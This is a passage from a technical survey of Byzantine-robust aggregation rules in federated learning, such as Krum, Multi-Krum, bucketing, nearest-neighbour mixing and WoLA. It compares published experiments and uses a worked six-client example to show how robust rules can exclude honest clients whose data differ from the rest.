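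Krum continues to reject client 5's gradient even as the model comes to fit the data of clients 1 to 4. Their gradients shrink towards zero together, but client 5's stays long, so it is still the furthest from the rest. Plain averaging would at this stage pull the model towards client 5's data, because client 5's gradient would make up most of the mean. Since Krum excludes that gradient, the final model fits client 5's data no better than the initial model did.

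Larger batches can't solve this problem, because they reduce only the noise within each client's gradient. Suppose the noise from one training example has an average squared length of 1. With one example per client, the honest spread in the six-client example is about 1.13. It falls to 0.41 with ten examples and 0.33 with 100, but neither larger batches nor momentum can bring it below 0.326, the spread of the exact gradients.

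### Krum without an attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on an uneven version of MNIST, in which the most common digit had about 500 times as many images as the rarest. They trained on 24 clients, all honest, for 4,500 rounds with 32 images per client per round. In one setup they shuffled the images among the clients. In the other they sorted the images by digit and gave each client an equal, consecutive share, so about half the clients held only the most common digit.

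On shuffled data, Krum reached 98.0% accuracy and plain averaging 98.8%. On sorted data, averaging stayed at 98.8% but Krum fell to 89.9%. The test images had the same uneven mix, so a model that recognised only the three most common digits would have scored about 87%. Taking the median of each parameter did worse than Krum, at 80.4%. The problem therefore affects other rules that look for a typical update, as well as those that measure distances.

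In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) compared aggregation rules on several tasks, first without attackers. For the artificial splits, they assigned each class to a group of clients. Each image went to its class's group with probability q and otherwise to another group at random. At q = 0.5 in a ten-class task, about half of a client's images come from one class and the rest are spread across the other nine, which is far less skewed than sorting the images by class. The table gives the percentage of test examples each model misclassified.

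| Task | Split | FedAvg | Krum | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | shuffled | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| MNIST | q = 0.5 | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | q = 0.5 | 10% | 16% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | q = 0.5 | 16% | 54% | 24% |
| Tissue images | q = 0.5 | 10% | 24% | 10% |
| Activity from phone sensors | 30 real users | 3% | 12% | 4% |

The CIFAR-10 result is the most striking, but it can't all be attributed to differing data. On MNIST, Krum did just as badly with shuffled data, because it uses one client's small batch per round and discards the rest. Cao and colleagues ran no shuffled version of CIFAR-10, so we don't know how much of the 38-point gap comes from skew. The phone-sensor task is useful because its clients are real people rather than an artificial split. Krum's error there was four times FedAvg's, but that task also has no shuffled version.

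### Copying an honest client

An attacker can exploit these differences by copying an honest client's update. Suppose client 6 copies client 1 and sends (1, 0). With f = 1, clients 1 and 6 each have a Krum score of 0.08, clients 2 to 4 each have 0.16, and client 5 has 5.28. Multi-Krum with m = 5 drops client 5, which is honest, and returns (0.96, 0) instead of the honest mean, (0.76, 0.2). When client 6 sent the reversed gradient (−1, 0), Multi-Krum dropped client 6 and returned exactly the honest mean.

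In what Karimireddy and colleagues call the mimic attack, all the hostile clients copy the same honest client, which gives it close neighbours and makes the other honest clients look more unusual. To choose which client to copy, the attackers watch the honest updates for about one pass through the data, find the direction in which those updates vary most, and pick the client furthest along it. Adding a little noise to each copy would get it past a server that rejects exact duplicates.

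They tested the attack on ordinary MNIST, with equal numbers of each digit, using 25 clients, five of them hostile. After 600 rounds, Krum reached 90.4% accuracy on shuffled data but only 37.3% when the images were sorted by digit among the 20 honest clients. Sorting left each digit with about two honest clients, so a victim and five copies of its update easily formed the tightest cluster. The plain average reached 92.7% under the same attack. Copying raises the victim's weight in the average from 5% to 24%, but the other 19 honest clients still supply 76%.

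### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is to average small random groups of updates before applying the rule:

1. Shuffle the n updates and divide them into buckets of at most s.
2. Average the updates in each bucket.
3. Run Krum, or another aggregation rule, on the bucket averages.

In the example with eleven numbers, buckets of two give Krum five pairs and one single client. Many pairs contain one client from each group and average to 0. Across all possible shuffles, Krum now outputs 0 about 98% of the time. An output of 0 is much closer to the true mean of −0.09 than −1 is.

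Averaging updates in buckets of s divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s. But one hostile update contaminates its whole bucket, so the hostile share can grow by up to a factor of s. With 20 clients and four attackers, buckets of two give ten inputs, up to four of them hostile, which violates Krum's original requirement that n exceed 2f + 2.

The bucketing theorem accounts for this by choosing the bucket size, s, according to the hostile share, δ. For Krum, it keeps the contaminated share of buckets below a quarter. The expected squared error of the output is then at most a constant times δρ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates. This bound shrinks to zero as the attackers disappear, but Krum's error without bucketing does not, as the example with eleven numbers shows. With 20 clients and one attacker, the theorem allows buckets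 of four. With four attackers, it allows only buckets of one, so bucketing has no effect.

In the experiments, buckets of two raised Krum's accuracy on the uneven, sorted data from 89.9% to 93.3%. Under the copying attack, accuracy rose from 37.3% to 53.2%, almost 40 points below plain averaging. Up to five of the 13 buckets contained a copy in that test, well over the theorem's limit of a quarter.

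Another test recorded which clients Krum chose when the hostile ones trained on wrongly labelled images. Without bucketing, Krum almost always chose a hostile client, probably because the attackers had access to the whole dataset while each honest client held images of only one or two digits, so the attackers' updates were more alike than the honest ones. Larger buckets spread Krum's choices more evenly across the clients.

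Of the robust rules compared, centred clipping did best in both main experiments, and it doesn't select clients. The server starts from a guess at the mean, shortens each update's deviation from that guess to a maximum length, and averages the results. Without bucketing, it reached 98.8% on the uneven, sorted data and 91.5% under the copying attack, just below the plain average. But someone has to choose the maximum length, and a good choice depends on how much the honest updates vary, which the server can't observe directly.

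### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues object to the randomness of bucketing. Its guarantee holds only on average over the shuffles, and an unlucky shuffle can leave the inputs almost as spread out as before. Over thousands of rounds, attackers get many such chances. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no chance:

1. For each update, find the n − f nearest updates, counting the update itself.
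2. Replace the update with their average.
3. Apply Krum or another rule to the n mixed updates.

In the six-client example, client 6 sends (−1, 0) and f = 1, so each mixed update is an average of five updates. The averages for clients 1 to 4 each exclude client 6's update and equal (0.76, 0.2). Client 5's average excludes client 3's update, which is further from client 5's than the attacker's is, and equals (0.36, 0.24). Four of the mixed updates are therefore identical, and Krum outputs their shared value, (0.76, 0.2), which is exactly the honest mean.

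The table shows what happens when client 6 switches to copying client 1. "Gain" is the fall in client 5's loss per unit step.

| Rule | Step, client 6 sends (−1, 0) | Gain | Step, client 6 copies client 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.47, 0.17) | 0.17 | (0.80, 0.17) | 0.17 |
| Krum | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | (0.76, 0.20) | 0.20 | (0.96, 0) | 0 |
| Mixing, then Krum | (0.76, 0.20) | 0.20 | (0.96, 0) | 0 |

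Mixing gives Krum the main benefit of Multi-Krum but has the same weakness. When client 6 copies client 1, only client 5's own average includes client 5.

Allouah and colleagues prove that if a rule has robustness coefficient κ, then mixing followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

8f(κ + 1)/(n − f).

For a rule whose κ stays bounded, the bound after mixing falls in proportion to the share of attackers. The universal lower bound does too, so no rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. But the factor of 8 is large. With 20 clients and one attacker, mixing lowers Bareilles and colleagues' upper bound for Krum from 6.2 to 3.0. With four attackers, it raises the bound from 7.8 to 17.5. By these formulas, mixing improves Krum's guarantee only when fewer than about 10% of clients are hostile. Since both figures are upper bounds, mixing may still help in practice when more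 are hostile.

Differing client data defeated selection by distance in Allouah and colleagues' MNIST experiments. They used 17 clients, four of them hostile, and drew class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1. Honest clients sent their momentum. The table shows the highest test accuracy during 800 rounds, averaged over five runs. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

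| Attack | Krum | Bucketing, then Krum | Mixing, then Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts in every parameter | 10.2% | 44.8% | 78.3% |
| Reversed honest mean, length tuned | 10.3% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Flipped labels | 12.8% | 56.2% | 93.1% |
| Reversed gradients | 51.2% | 47.5% | 82.4% |
| Copying | 86.8% | 94.9% | 97.7% |

Krum alone was close to random guessing under three of the five attacks, even with momentum. Mixing was best in every row, although 70.1% is 28 points below the result without attackers. Copying did much less harm here than in Karimireddy and colleagues' test, perhaps because many clients held several digits. Using each run's highest accuracy also overstates the performance of a method whose accuracy later falls.

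Mixing requires on the order of n²d operations, as Krum does, so adding it roughly doubles the server's work. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) criticizes such methods for this extra computation and warns that pre-aggregation can lower the share of attackers a rule tolerates. Bucketing clearly does lower that share, but Allouah and colleagues' result for mixing still allows any f below n/2.

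### Making honest clients agree

Bucketing and mixing act on updates that have already diverged. Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, try to prevent the divergence. In their method, WoLA (Worker Label Alignment), each client multiplies the loss on every example of class c by q꜀/p꜀, where p꜀ is the share of class c in the client's own data and q꜀ is its share in a target mix that all clients use.

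Suppose a client's data is 80% cats and 20% dogs, and the target is half of each. The client multiplies its losses on cats by 0.625 and on dogs by 2.5, which gives the gradient it would have had with equal numbers of each. If cats look similar across clients, and so do dogs, the honest gradients become nearly equal. If the target is the overall class mix, the average honest gradient also stays about the same, so training still leads toward the same model.

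WoLA addresses only label skew, so it can't align the gradients of hospitals whose scanners produce different images of the same disease. It also can't compensate for a class missing from a client's data. If a client has only cat images, WoLA multiplies all its losses by the same number, which shortens its gradient without changing its direction. WoLA would therefore do little for the one-digit clients in Karimireddy and colleagues' sorted data.

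Erbani and colleagues tested WoLA with 17 clients and four rules: Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, the median of each parameter and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at α = 0.3, averaged over all of training, the four rules and five attacks, so it doesn't show Multi-Krum's accuracy separately.

| Hostile clients | Rule alone | Bucketing | Mixing | WoLA | WoLA and mixing |
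|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.9% | 52.8% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 65.4% |
| 4 | 36.7% | 37.5% | 48.7% | 54.0% | 60.1% |
| 6 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 32.5% | 38.9% | 49.0% |
| 8 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 22.5% | 20.3% | 34.2% |

Bucketing has no effect with six or eight attackers because the recommended bucket size is then one. WoLA combined with mixing does best throughout. With four attackers, under the most damaging attack for each method, the combination reached 49.7% and mixing alone reached 17.9%. The average honest spread during training, also with four attackers, was 5.0 with mixing alone and 1.2 with WoLA alone, which is consistent with the reweighting aligning the gradients.

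WoLA can also reduce accuracy. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, mixing alone reached 69.6% with two attackers at α = 0.3, and adding WoLA lowered this to 64.0%. With so many classes and such uneven data, many clients probably had few or no examples of some classes, so WoLA would have put large weights on a handful of records. In the same setting on Fashion-MNIST, adding WoLA lowered accuracy slightly, from 79.4% to 78.5%.

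If the server has no outside knowledge of the target mix, it must ask clients for their class proportions, which reduces their privacy somewhat and gives attackers something else to falsify. Erbani and colleagues had every attacker claim to hold only the rarest class, and the server took the geometric median of the reports. On CIFAR-10 with four attackers, the false reports lowered the combination's accuracy only from 60.1% to 58.2%. With eight attackers, accuracy fell from 34.2% to 21.3%, below the 22.5% for mixing without WoLA.

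### Comparing updates in fewer directions

*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tries to use the history of training to make honest updates easier to recognise. The server stores the last 50 combined steps and finds the main directions in which they vary. It compares the new updates along those directions only and selects the n − f − 2 with the lowest Krum scores. It then discards any selected update with an unusually large part outside those directions and averages the rest.

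They tested it on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, sampling ten of 100 clients per round. The table gives accuracy averaged over all rounds. Every row except the first has two attackers.

| Attack | Krum | Multi-Krum | SpectralKrum | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 51.7% | 44.5% | 57.8% |
| Flipped labels | 27.3% | 50.4% | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Shift within the honest range | 26.4% | 50.8% | 48.7% | 56.4% |
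| Reversed gradients | 26.4% | 50.9% | 49.7% | 52.1% |
| Slow corruption of the stored steps | 27.4% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 54.7% |
| Imitation of the main directions | 26.4% | 51.0% | 49.7% | 39.6% |

SpectralKrum and Multi-Krum both do much better than Krum, which suggests that the gain comes from averaging several updates. SpectralKrum never beats Multi-Krum by more than 0.05 points, and it takes about 1.3 seconds of computation per round, compared with 8 milliseconds for Multi-Krum. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that SpectralKrum helps little when hostile updates lie in the same directions as honest ones, as they do with flipped labels.

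The stored history may also reinforce the exclusion of unusual clients. If every past step in the six-client example was close to (1, 0), client 5's gradient of (0, 1) lies entirely outside the recorded directions. The server would then treat it as suspicious because earlier rounds ignored client 5. This could explain why SpectralKrum scores seven points lower than Multi-Krum when nobody attacks, though Tripathi and colleagues didn't test this.

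### The error that no rule removes

When client 6 copies client 1, the server receives five vectors near (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). It would receive the same six vectors if client 6 were honest and client 5 were the attacker. The mean of the honest clients' vectors is (0.76, 0.2) in the first case and (0.96, 0) in the second. These means are 0.28 apart, so any output the server chooses is at least 0.14 from the honest mean in one of the two cases.

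The same argument applies to a whole training run. Suppose each client's loss is half the squared distance from the model to that client's vector, using the same six vectors. The best model for the honest clients is the mean of their vectors. The two cases look identical to the server in every round, so even with perfect memory, exact gradients and unlimited time, it ends at least 0.14 from the best model in one of them.

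Karimireddy and colleagues prove the limit mentioned earlier, that no training algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below a constant times (f/n)G², where G² bounds the spread among honest clients. The limit exists because a server that sees only what clients send can't tell a hostile client from an honest one with unusual data. Bucketing and mixing reach this limit up to a constant factor when there are few enough attackers.

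The limit matters less if the honest spread shrinks to zero as training succeeds. This can happen when a model is large enough to fit every client's data at once, since all the honest gradients then approach zero. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach a stationary point of the average honest loss if the ratio of the spread to the squared length of the average honest gradient is always below 1/(60cδ), where the constant c describes the aggregation rule. Even with c = 1, the ratio would have to stay below 0.083 if a fifth of clients were hostile. In the six-client example it is 0.53. Karimireddy and colleagues found lower ratios in wider networks, but the condition is strict, and no model can fit every client's data if clients need different outputs for the same input.

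A server with trusted data can avoid the limit because it no longer depends entirely on the clients. In FLTrust, the server computes its own update from about 100 clean examples. It weights each client's update by the cosine of the angle between that update and its own, giving no weight if the cosine is negative, and scales all the updates to the same length. On CIFAR-10, the trained model's error was 18% without an attack and at most 20% under the five attacks Cao and colleagues tried, in which 20 of 100 clients were hostile.

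Whoever collects those examples then decides which clients count as unusual. If the server's data resemble those of clients 1 to 4 and its own update is (1, 0), client 5 gets zero weight, while an attacker that copies client 1 gets full weight. Cao and colleagues tested biased reference data on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, the error rose only to 21% when 60% of the server's examples came from one class, but it reached 90%, the same as guessing, when 80% did.

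## What comparisons between the methods show

FedMGDA usually gives more weight to an honest client with unusual data, while Krum leaves that client out. They differ because the two rules are based on different assumptions.

| | FedMGDA and FedMGDA+ | Krum | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest update is | the gradient of that client's own loss | a noisy estimate of one gradient that all honest clients share | the same as for Krum |
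| The server must know | only the updates for FedMGDA; also preset weights and ε for FedMGDA+ | f | f and m |
| Guarantee | no participant's loss rises, given exact gradients, small steps and no weight limits | the average step makes progress, given at most f attackers and little noise | the same kind as Krum's, with a tighter error bound at m = n − f |
| Server's computation | order n²d, plus a search over n weights | order n²d | order n²d |
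| An honest outlier | usually gains weight | has no effect on the step | counts only if its score is among the m lowest |

Krum's analysis assumes that honest clients all estimate the same gradient. The later bounds on the robustness coefficient don't rely on this assumption, but the error they allow grows as the honest clients' updates differ more from one another.

### The same attacks on each rule

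The table compares the methods on the six-client example by how much client 5's loss falls per unit step. The server always expects one attacker (f = 1), and Multi-Krum averages m = n − f updates, which is 4 when client 6 is absent and 5 otherwise.

| Client 6 | Plain average | MGDA | Krum | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is absent | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| sends (−1, 0) | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
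| sends (−8.36, −2.2) | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| copies client 1 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| sends (0, 0) | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tester could make either rule look better by choosing the attack. Copying client 1's gradient hurts client 5 under Multi-Krum but not under MGDA, because a repeated vector leaves the convex hull unchanged. Reversing client 1's gradient stalls MGDA but not Multi-Krum. With a vector of zeros, client 5 loses its progress under both rules. The zero vector stalls MGDA by putting the origin in the hull, and it takes client 5's place in Multi-Krum's average because it lies closer to the other updates than g₅ does.

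Most larger experiments have tested the two families separately. Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues tested FedMGDA+ under attack alongside q-FedAvg, agnostic federated learning and plain averaging. Hu, Ho and Yu did the same for MGDA alongside other rules that avoid conflict between clients. The recent tests of Krum described below compare it with medians, trimmed means and newer robust rules, but not with FedMGDA+.

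Comparing figures across studies doesn't show which method is more robust. On Fashion-MNIST, FedMGDA+ reached 67.4% accuracy in Pan and colleagues' test when ten of 100 clients sent random vectors. Multi-Krum reached 79.8% in *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) when three of ten clients sent noisy updates. Much of the difference may be unrelated to robustness, because FedMGDA+ reached only 71.4% in Pan and colleagues' setting even without an attack.

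### Krum and Multi-Krum as baselines

Kritharakis and colleagues' own method, FedGreed, uses trusted data on the server. The server ranks the clients' models by their loss on that data, starts from the best one, and keeps averaging in the next as long as the loss falls. They trained for 50 rounds with ten clients, began the attack at round ten, and averaged accuracy over the rounds that followed. They gave Krum the true number of attackers and set m to the number of honest clients. These are the results with three attackers:

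| Data | α | Attack | Plain average | Krum | Multi-Krum | FedGreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | Flipped labels | 81.5% | 75.3% | 73.3% | 87.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | Added noise | 28.9% | 75.8% | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Flipped labels | 63.6% | 23.5% | 59.8% | 77.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Added noise | 17.2% | 31.4% | 79.8% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | Flipped labels | 53.8% | 34.4% | 49.7% | 63.2% |
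| CIFAR-10 | 1 | Added noise | 11.0% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | Flipped labels | 34.8% | 16.4% | 23.2% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | Added noise | 10.1% | 16.0% | 23.8% | 10.2% |

Multi-Krum beat the plain average in all four tests with noise and lost to it in all four with flipped labels. The noise has a variance of 0.1 in every parameter, which puts a hostile update far from the honest ones. A client with flipped labels still trains normally, so its update can look like one from an honest client with a different mix of classes.

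FedGreed failed under noise at α = 0.1. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that a model trained on very skewed data may do so badly on the server's data that a noisy model scores just as well. Multi-Krum did much better on Fashion-MNIST in the same setting, although it had no trusted data.

Label skew hurt Krum even when nobody attacked. On Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy fell from 77.2% at α = 1 to 21.5% at the more skewed α = 0.1, while the plain average fell only from 88.8% to 82.3%. Multi-Krum reached 82.0% at α = 0.1, but this is probably weak evidence about its selection rule. If m equals the number of honest clients, then m is ten when nobody attacks, which makes Multi-Krum a plain average.

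Kritharakis and colleagues also tested five and eight attackers among ten clients, but Krum's guarantee covers at most three. At f = 8, the Krum score has no neighbours left to count, so it can't rank the updates.

Multi-Krum's best recent results come from Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*. They trained a much larger network on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and mild label skew (α = 0.5), and again set m to the number of honest clients. In one attack, hostile clients reversed their updates and quadrupled their length. In the other, they planted a backdoor, which makes the model misclassify images that contain a small pattern of pixels. The table shows the results with eight attackers.

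| Rule | Accuracy, reversed updates | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10% | 100% |
| Median of each parameter | 64% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 64% | 100% |
| Geometric median | 78% | 96% |
| Multi-Krum | 88% | 8% |
| Bayesian rule | 88% | 8% |

Multi-Krum matched the new Bayesian rule and clearly beat every older rule, but its result against backdoor attacks depends on the attacker. Subramanian and colleagues tailored an attack to the selection rule, and it got past Multi-Krum almost every time.

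Das and Sen (2026), in *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, left Krum and its variants out of their comparison because of "extreme instability". They argue that one wrong selection can bring accuracy close to zero, but give no figures for Krum. The argument is sound for Krum but weaker for Multi-Krum, which averages any hostile update it selects with others. Das and Sen compared rules with 20% to 70% of clients hostile. Krum could have had a guarantee over much of the lower half of that range, but the comparison doesn't show how it would have performed there.

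### Two attackers among four clients

Krum did surprisingly well in a recent study of aircraft maintenance. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) used simulated sensor records from NASA to train a small network that predicts how many more flights an engine can make before it fails. Each of four clients had 50 engines. Clients 1 and 2 had engines with one type of fault, and clients 3 and 4 had engines with two. The table gives the root mean square error of the predictions, in flights, with the standard deviation over five random seeds. The trimmed mean and the median share a column because they are the same rule with four clients.

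| Attack | FedAvg | Trimmed mean, median | Krum, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 ± 0.8 | 16.7 ± 0.5 | 18.7 ± 1.7 |
| One client flips its fault labels | 28.7 ± 2.2 | 21.7 ± 1.3 | 23.8 ± 10.0 |
| One client sends −10 times its update | 84.0 ± 0.0 | 25.8 ± 8.7 | 23.8 ± 10.0 |
| Two clients send −10 times their updates | 84.0 ± 0.0 | 84.0 ± 0.0 | 24.0 ± 9.9 |

Only Krum withstood two attackers. As Mitra and colleagues note, its theorem doesn't cover this case, since it requires at least five clients for even one attacker. The details of the attack help explain the result. With n = 4 and f = 1, a Krum score counts a single neighbour, so Krum picks an update from the closest pair. The attackers each multiplied a different honest update by −10, which made their updates ten times as far apart as the honest ones had been. The closest pair was therefore almost certainly from clients 1 and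 2, who were honest and had the same type of data.

The attackers agreed to attack but not on what to send, though Mitra and colleagues call this attack coordinated. If the two had sent identical vectors, each vector would have had a Krum score of zero, and Krum would have picked one of them.

The high variance comes mostly from one seed, whose run ended with an error near 41, while the other four runs ended near 19. Mitra and colleagues suggest in one place that Krum sometimes picked an attacker, and in another that it picked an honest client whose model fitted badly. The second explanation is more plausible, because Krum's results were identical whether the single attacker flipped its labels or multiplied its update by −10 or −2. That would be very unlikely if Krum had been using the attacker's updates.

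Krum withstood the attack, but its clients would have done better on average by training alone. Clients that trained without sharing anything had an average error of 17.9, and Krum's error was higher than that even with no attacker.

With six clients, Krum's error under two attackers was 20.6 ± 2.2 at f = 1 and 20.8 ± 1.2 at f = 2, while the median's was 37.3 and the trimmed mean's stayed at 84.0. On harder data with six operating conditions and four clients, Krum was again the only rule to withstand two attackers, with an error of 31.6 compared with 87.1. But when one client flipped its labels, Krum's error was 31.5, higher than FedAvg's 28.1.

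### Settings that change the ranking

In most of these tests, the server is given the number of attackers, f, or the number of updates to keep. Yang and Imam (2025), in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, propose ArKrum, a rule that estimates f from the distances between updates. For each update, ArKrum sorts the distances to the others, removes extreme values and finds the point that best divides the rest into a near group and a far group. It then averages the updates nearest to the one with the lowest Krum score. With 48 of 100 clients hostile, ArKrum was about as accurate as Krum and Multi-Krum in most cases, and the rules that average several updates were more stable than those that pick one.

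This kind of estimate can't distinguish an attacker from an outlier. In the six-client example, ArKrum's filter treats client 1's distances to client 5 and to the attacker as extreme and removes both.

A cautious choice of m can do little harm when clients have similar data. Karakulev and colleagues kept m at 12 of 20 while they varied the hostile share from zero to 40%, and Multi-Krum blocked the backdoor throughout. A cautious m does more harm to unusual clients such as client 5, which gains nothing from the caution when there is no attacker.

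Sampling clients makes f uncertain even if the server knows the total number of attackers. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are hostile and the server samples ten per round. A sample contains two attackers on average, but about 32% of samples contain more than two. About 11% contain at least four, which is more than Krum can tolerate with ten clients. Mitra et al. and Kritharakis et al. had every client take part in every round, so this problem did not arise in their tests.

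The server's step size also affects the comparison. With the five honest clients, MGDA's direction has length 0.62 and Krum's has length 1, so MGDA moves more slowly if both rules use the same step size. FedMGDA+ is especially sensitive to how the step size decays, as its collapse to 6.5% on CIFAR-10 showed. If researchers tuned only one family of methods, the difference in results would mostly reflect that tuning.

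Reporting each run's best round can favour unstable rules, because a rule whose accuracy swings from round to round gains more from this than a steady one. Mitra and colleagues reported the best round, which they chose using the test data. They argue that this can't favour any rule because they treated all rules alike, but equal treatment doesn't remove the advantage.

Finally, the FedMGDA+ experiments report the accuracy of the worst 5% of clients, while the Krum studies above mainly report results on pooled test data. If a model scores 95% for 95 clients and 20% for the other five, its pooled accuracy is about 91%. A rule can therefore exclude unusual clients completely and still score well on pooled accuracy, the usual measure.

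### Reducing weights instead of dropping clients

Several methods try to combine robustness with inclusion by giving clients different weights. Capped MGDA does this starting from the common descent direction. In 2024, Errami and Bergou, in *Tolerating Outliers*, started from the other side, with rules such as Multi-Krum. They treat each client's loss as a separate objective, as FedMGDA does, but set the weights by a formula instead of searching for the shortest vector:

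1. The server runs a robust rule and records its output R.
2. Each client that the rule kept gets a weight of α_t.
3. Each client i that the rule dropped gets a weight of α_b · min(1, 1/‖gᵢ − R‖), so distant updates count for less.
4. The server scales the weights to sum to one and averages all the updates.

In the six-client example, with both constants equal to 1, this helps client 5 when client 6 copies client 1. Multi-Krum drops client 5, but the formula readmits it with a weight of 0.72 before scaling, which raises client 5's gain from zero to 0.13. When client 6 sends (−1, 0), the formula readmits the attacker too, and client 5's gain falls slightly, from 0.20 to 0.18.

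Errami and Bergou tested the method against six attacks on MNIST, with strong label skew (α = 0.1) and 20% of clients hostile. The table gives each version's average and lowest accuracy across the attacks, using the highest accuracy it reached during training under each attack.

| Rule | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 89.8% | 85.9% |
| Multi-Krum with readmission | 92.6% | 86.8% |
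| Bucketing, then Multi-Krum | 92.7% | 86.1% |
| Mixing, then Multi-Krum | 80.8% | 51.5% |

Readmission helped Multi-Krum a little, about as much as bucketing. It helped the median of each parameter far more, raising its lowest accuracy from 12.8% to 85.0%. Mixing did worst here, although Allouah and colleagues found that it beat bucketing under every attack they tried with Krum. The two studies differ in the selection rule and other details, and the reversal shows that a ranking of defences from one setup may not hold in another.

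The formula has a weakness that doesn't show up in these tests. It compares distances with the fixed number 1, so it gives full weight to any update at a distance below 1, however short the honest gradients are. Suppose 16 honest clients all send the same gradient, of length 0.01, and four attackers send vectors of length 0.9 in the opposite direction. Multi-Krum drops all four attackers. Readmission brings them back at full weight, and the server takes a step in the wrong direction that is 17 times as long as the honest gradient.

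Errami and Bergou's theorem allows for such an error because its bound includes a term that depends on α_b/α_t and stays positive even when all honest clients agree. The combined rule therefore has no finite robustness coefficient. Lowering α_b reduces the error, but Errami and Bergou found that equal constants worked best overall.

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, learn the weights during training. Their method, FedLAW, looks for weights that minimise the weighted loss after the step, Σλᵢfᵢ(w − ηΣλⱼgⱼ). It caps each weight and limits how many clients can have any weight at all. For a small step size η, the quantity it minimises is approximately

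Σλᵢfᵢ(w) − η‖Σλᵢgᵢ‖².

FedLAW therefore favours clients with low losses and a long combined gradient, whereas MGDA minimises the combined gradient's length. Gradients add up to a long vector when they point the same way, so in practice FedLAW resembles Multi-Krum more than FedMGDA. In the six-client example, assume that the losses are equal and that FedLAW must give five clients a weight of 0.2 each. If client 6 sends (−1, 0), dropping it gives the longest combined gradient, with length 0.79. If client 6 copies client 1, dropping client 5 gives the longest, at 0.96. Client 5 therefore loses its influence only in the second case, as it does under Multi-Krum.

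Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 clients. On CIFAR-10, with moderate label skew and 40% of clients flipping their labels, it reached 70.5% accuracy. Bulyan was the best of the other rules, which included Krum, at 62.2%. FedLAW needs two exchanges with the clients for every step of the model and relies on the losses the clients report.

Karakulev and colleagues' Bayesian rule needs neither reported losses nor a value for f. It starts with the plain average and uses each update's distance from it to estimate how likely that client is to be honest. It then recomputes the average with those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the average stops changing. Updates farther from the average still get less weight, so an honest outlier loses influence much as it does under Krum.

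Das and Sen's method, FedAOT, adjusts each client's weight to reduce the model's loss on validation data held by the server. A client's weight grows if its update has a large inner product with the gradient of that loss. On MNIST, FedAOT reached 97.8% accuracy when 90% of clients flipped their labels. No rule could guarantee that result without trusted data. But if the server's gradient were (1, 0), client 5's inner product with it would be zero, and its share would shrink as the weights of clients 1 to 4 grew. Das and Sen say the method still needs testing on strongly skewed data.

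Mitra and colleagues instead let each client keep its own output layers and had the server use Krum only for the shared layers. This cut the success rate of a backdoor attack to 2.8%, from 63.3% when the server averaged the shared layers. The prediction error rose from 15.8 to 17.6 cycles, because Krum still discarded three of the four clients' updates each round. Private output layers let a client adapt the model to its own data but don't give it any influence over the shared layers.

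### What a fair comparison would report

A fair test would run FedMGDA+, Krum, Multi-Krum and a plain average on the same clients, network and attacks. It would report:

- the number of clients, attackers and participants per round, along with results when the server's f is correct, too low and too high;
- the value of m for Multi-Krum and ε for FedMGDA+, and which version of each rule the server used, since Yang and Imam's Multi-Krum averages the updates nearest to the winner instead of those with the lowest scores;
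- results without an attack, with f and m still set as if attackers were present;
- results under reversed gradients, zero vectors, copied updates, flipped labels and small shifts in every parameter, plus an attack fitted to each rule;
- results on shuffled data, on several levels of label skew and on at least one dataset with natural client boundaries;
- the server step size and its decay for each rule, tuned with equal effort on data separate from the test set;
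- the mean accuracy of honest clients and the accuracy of the worst 5% of them at the end of training, for every random seed.
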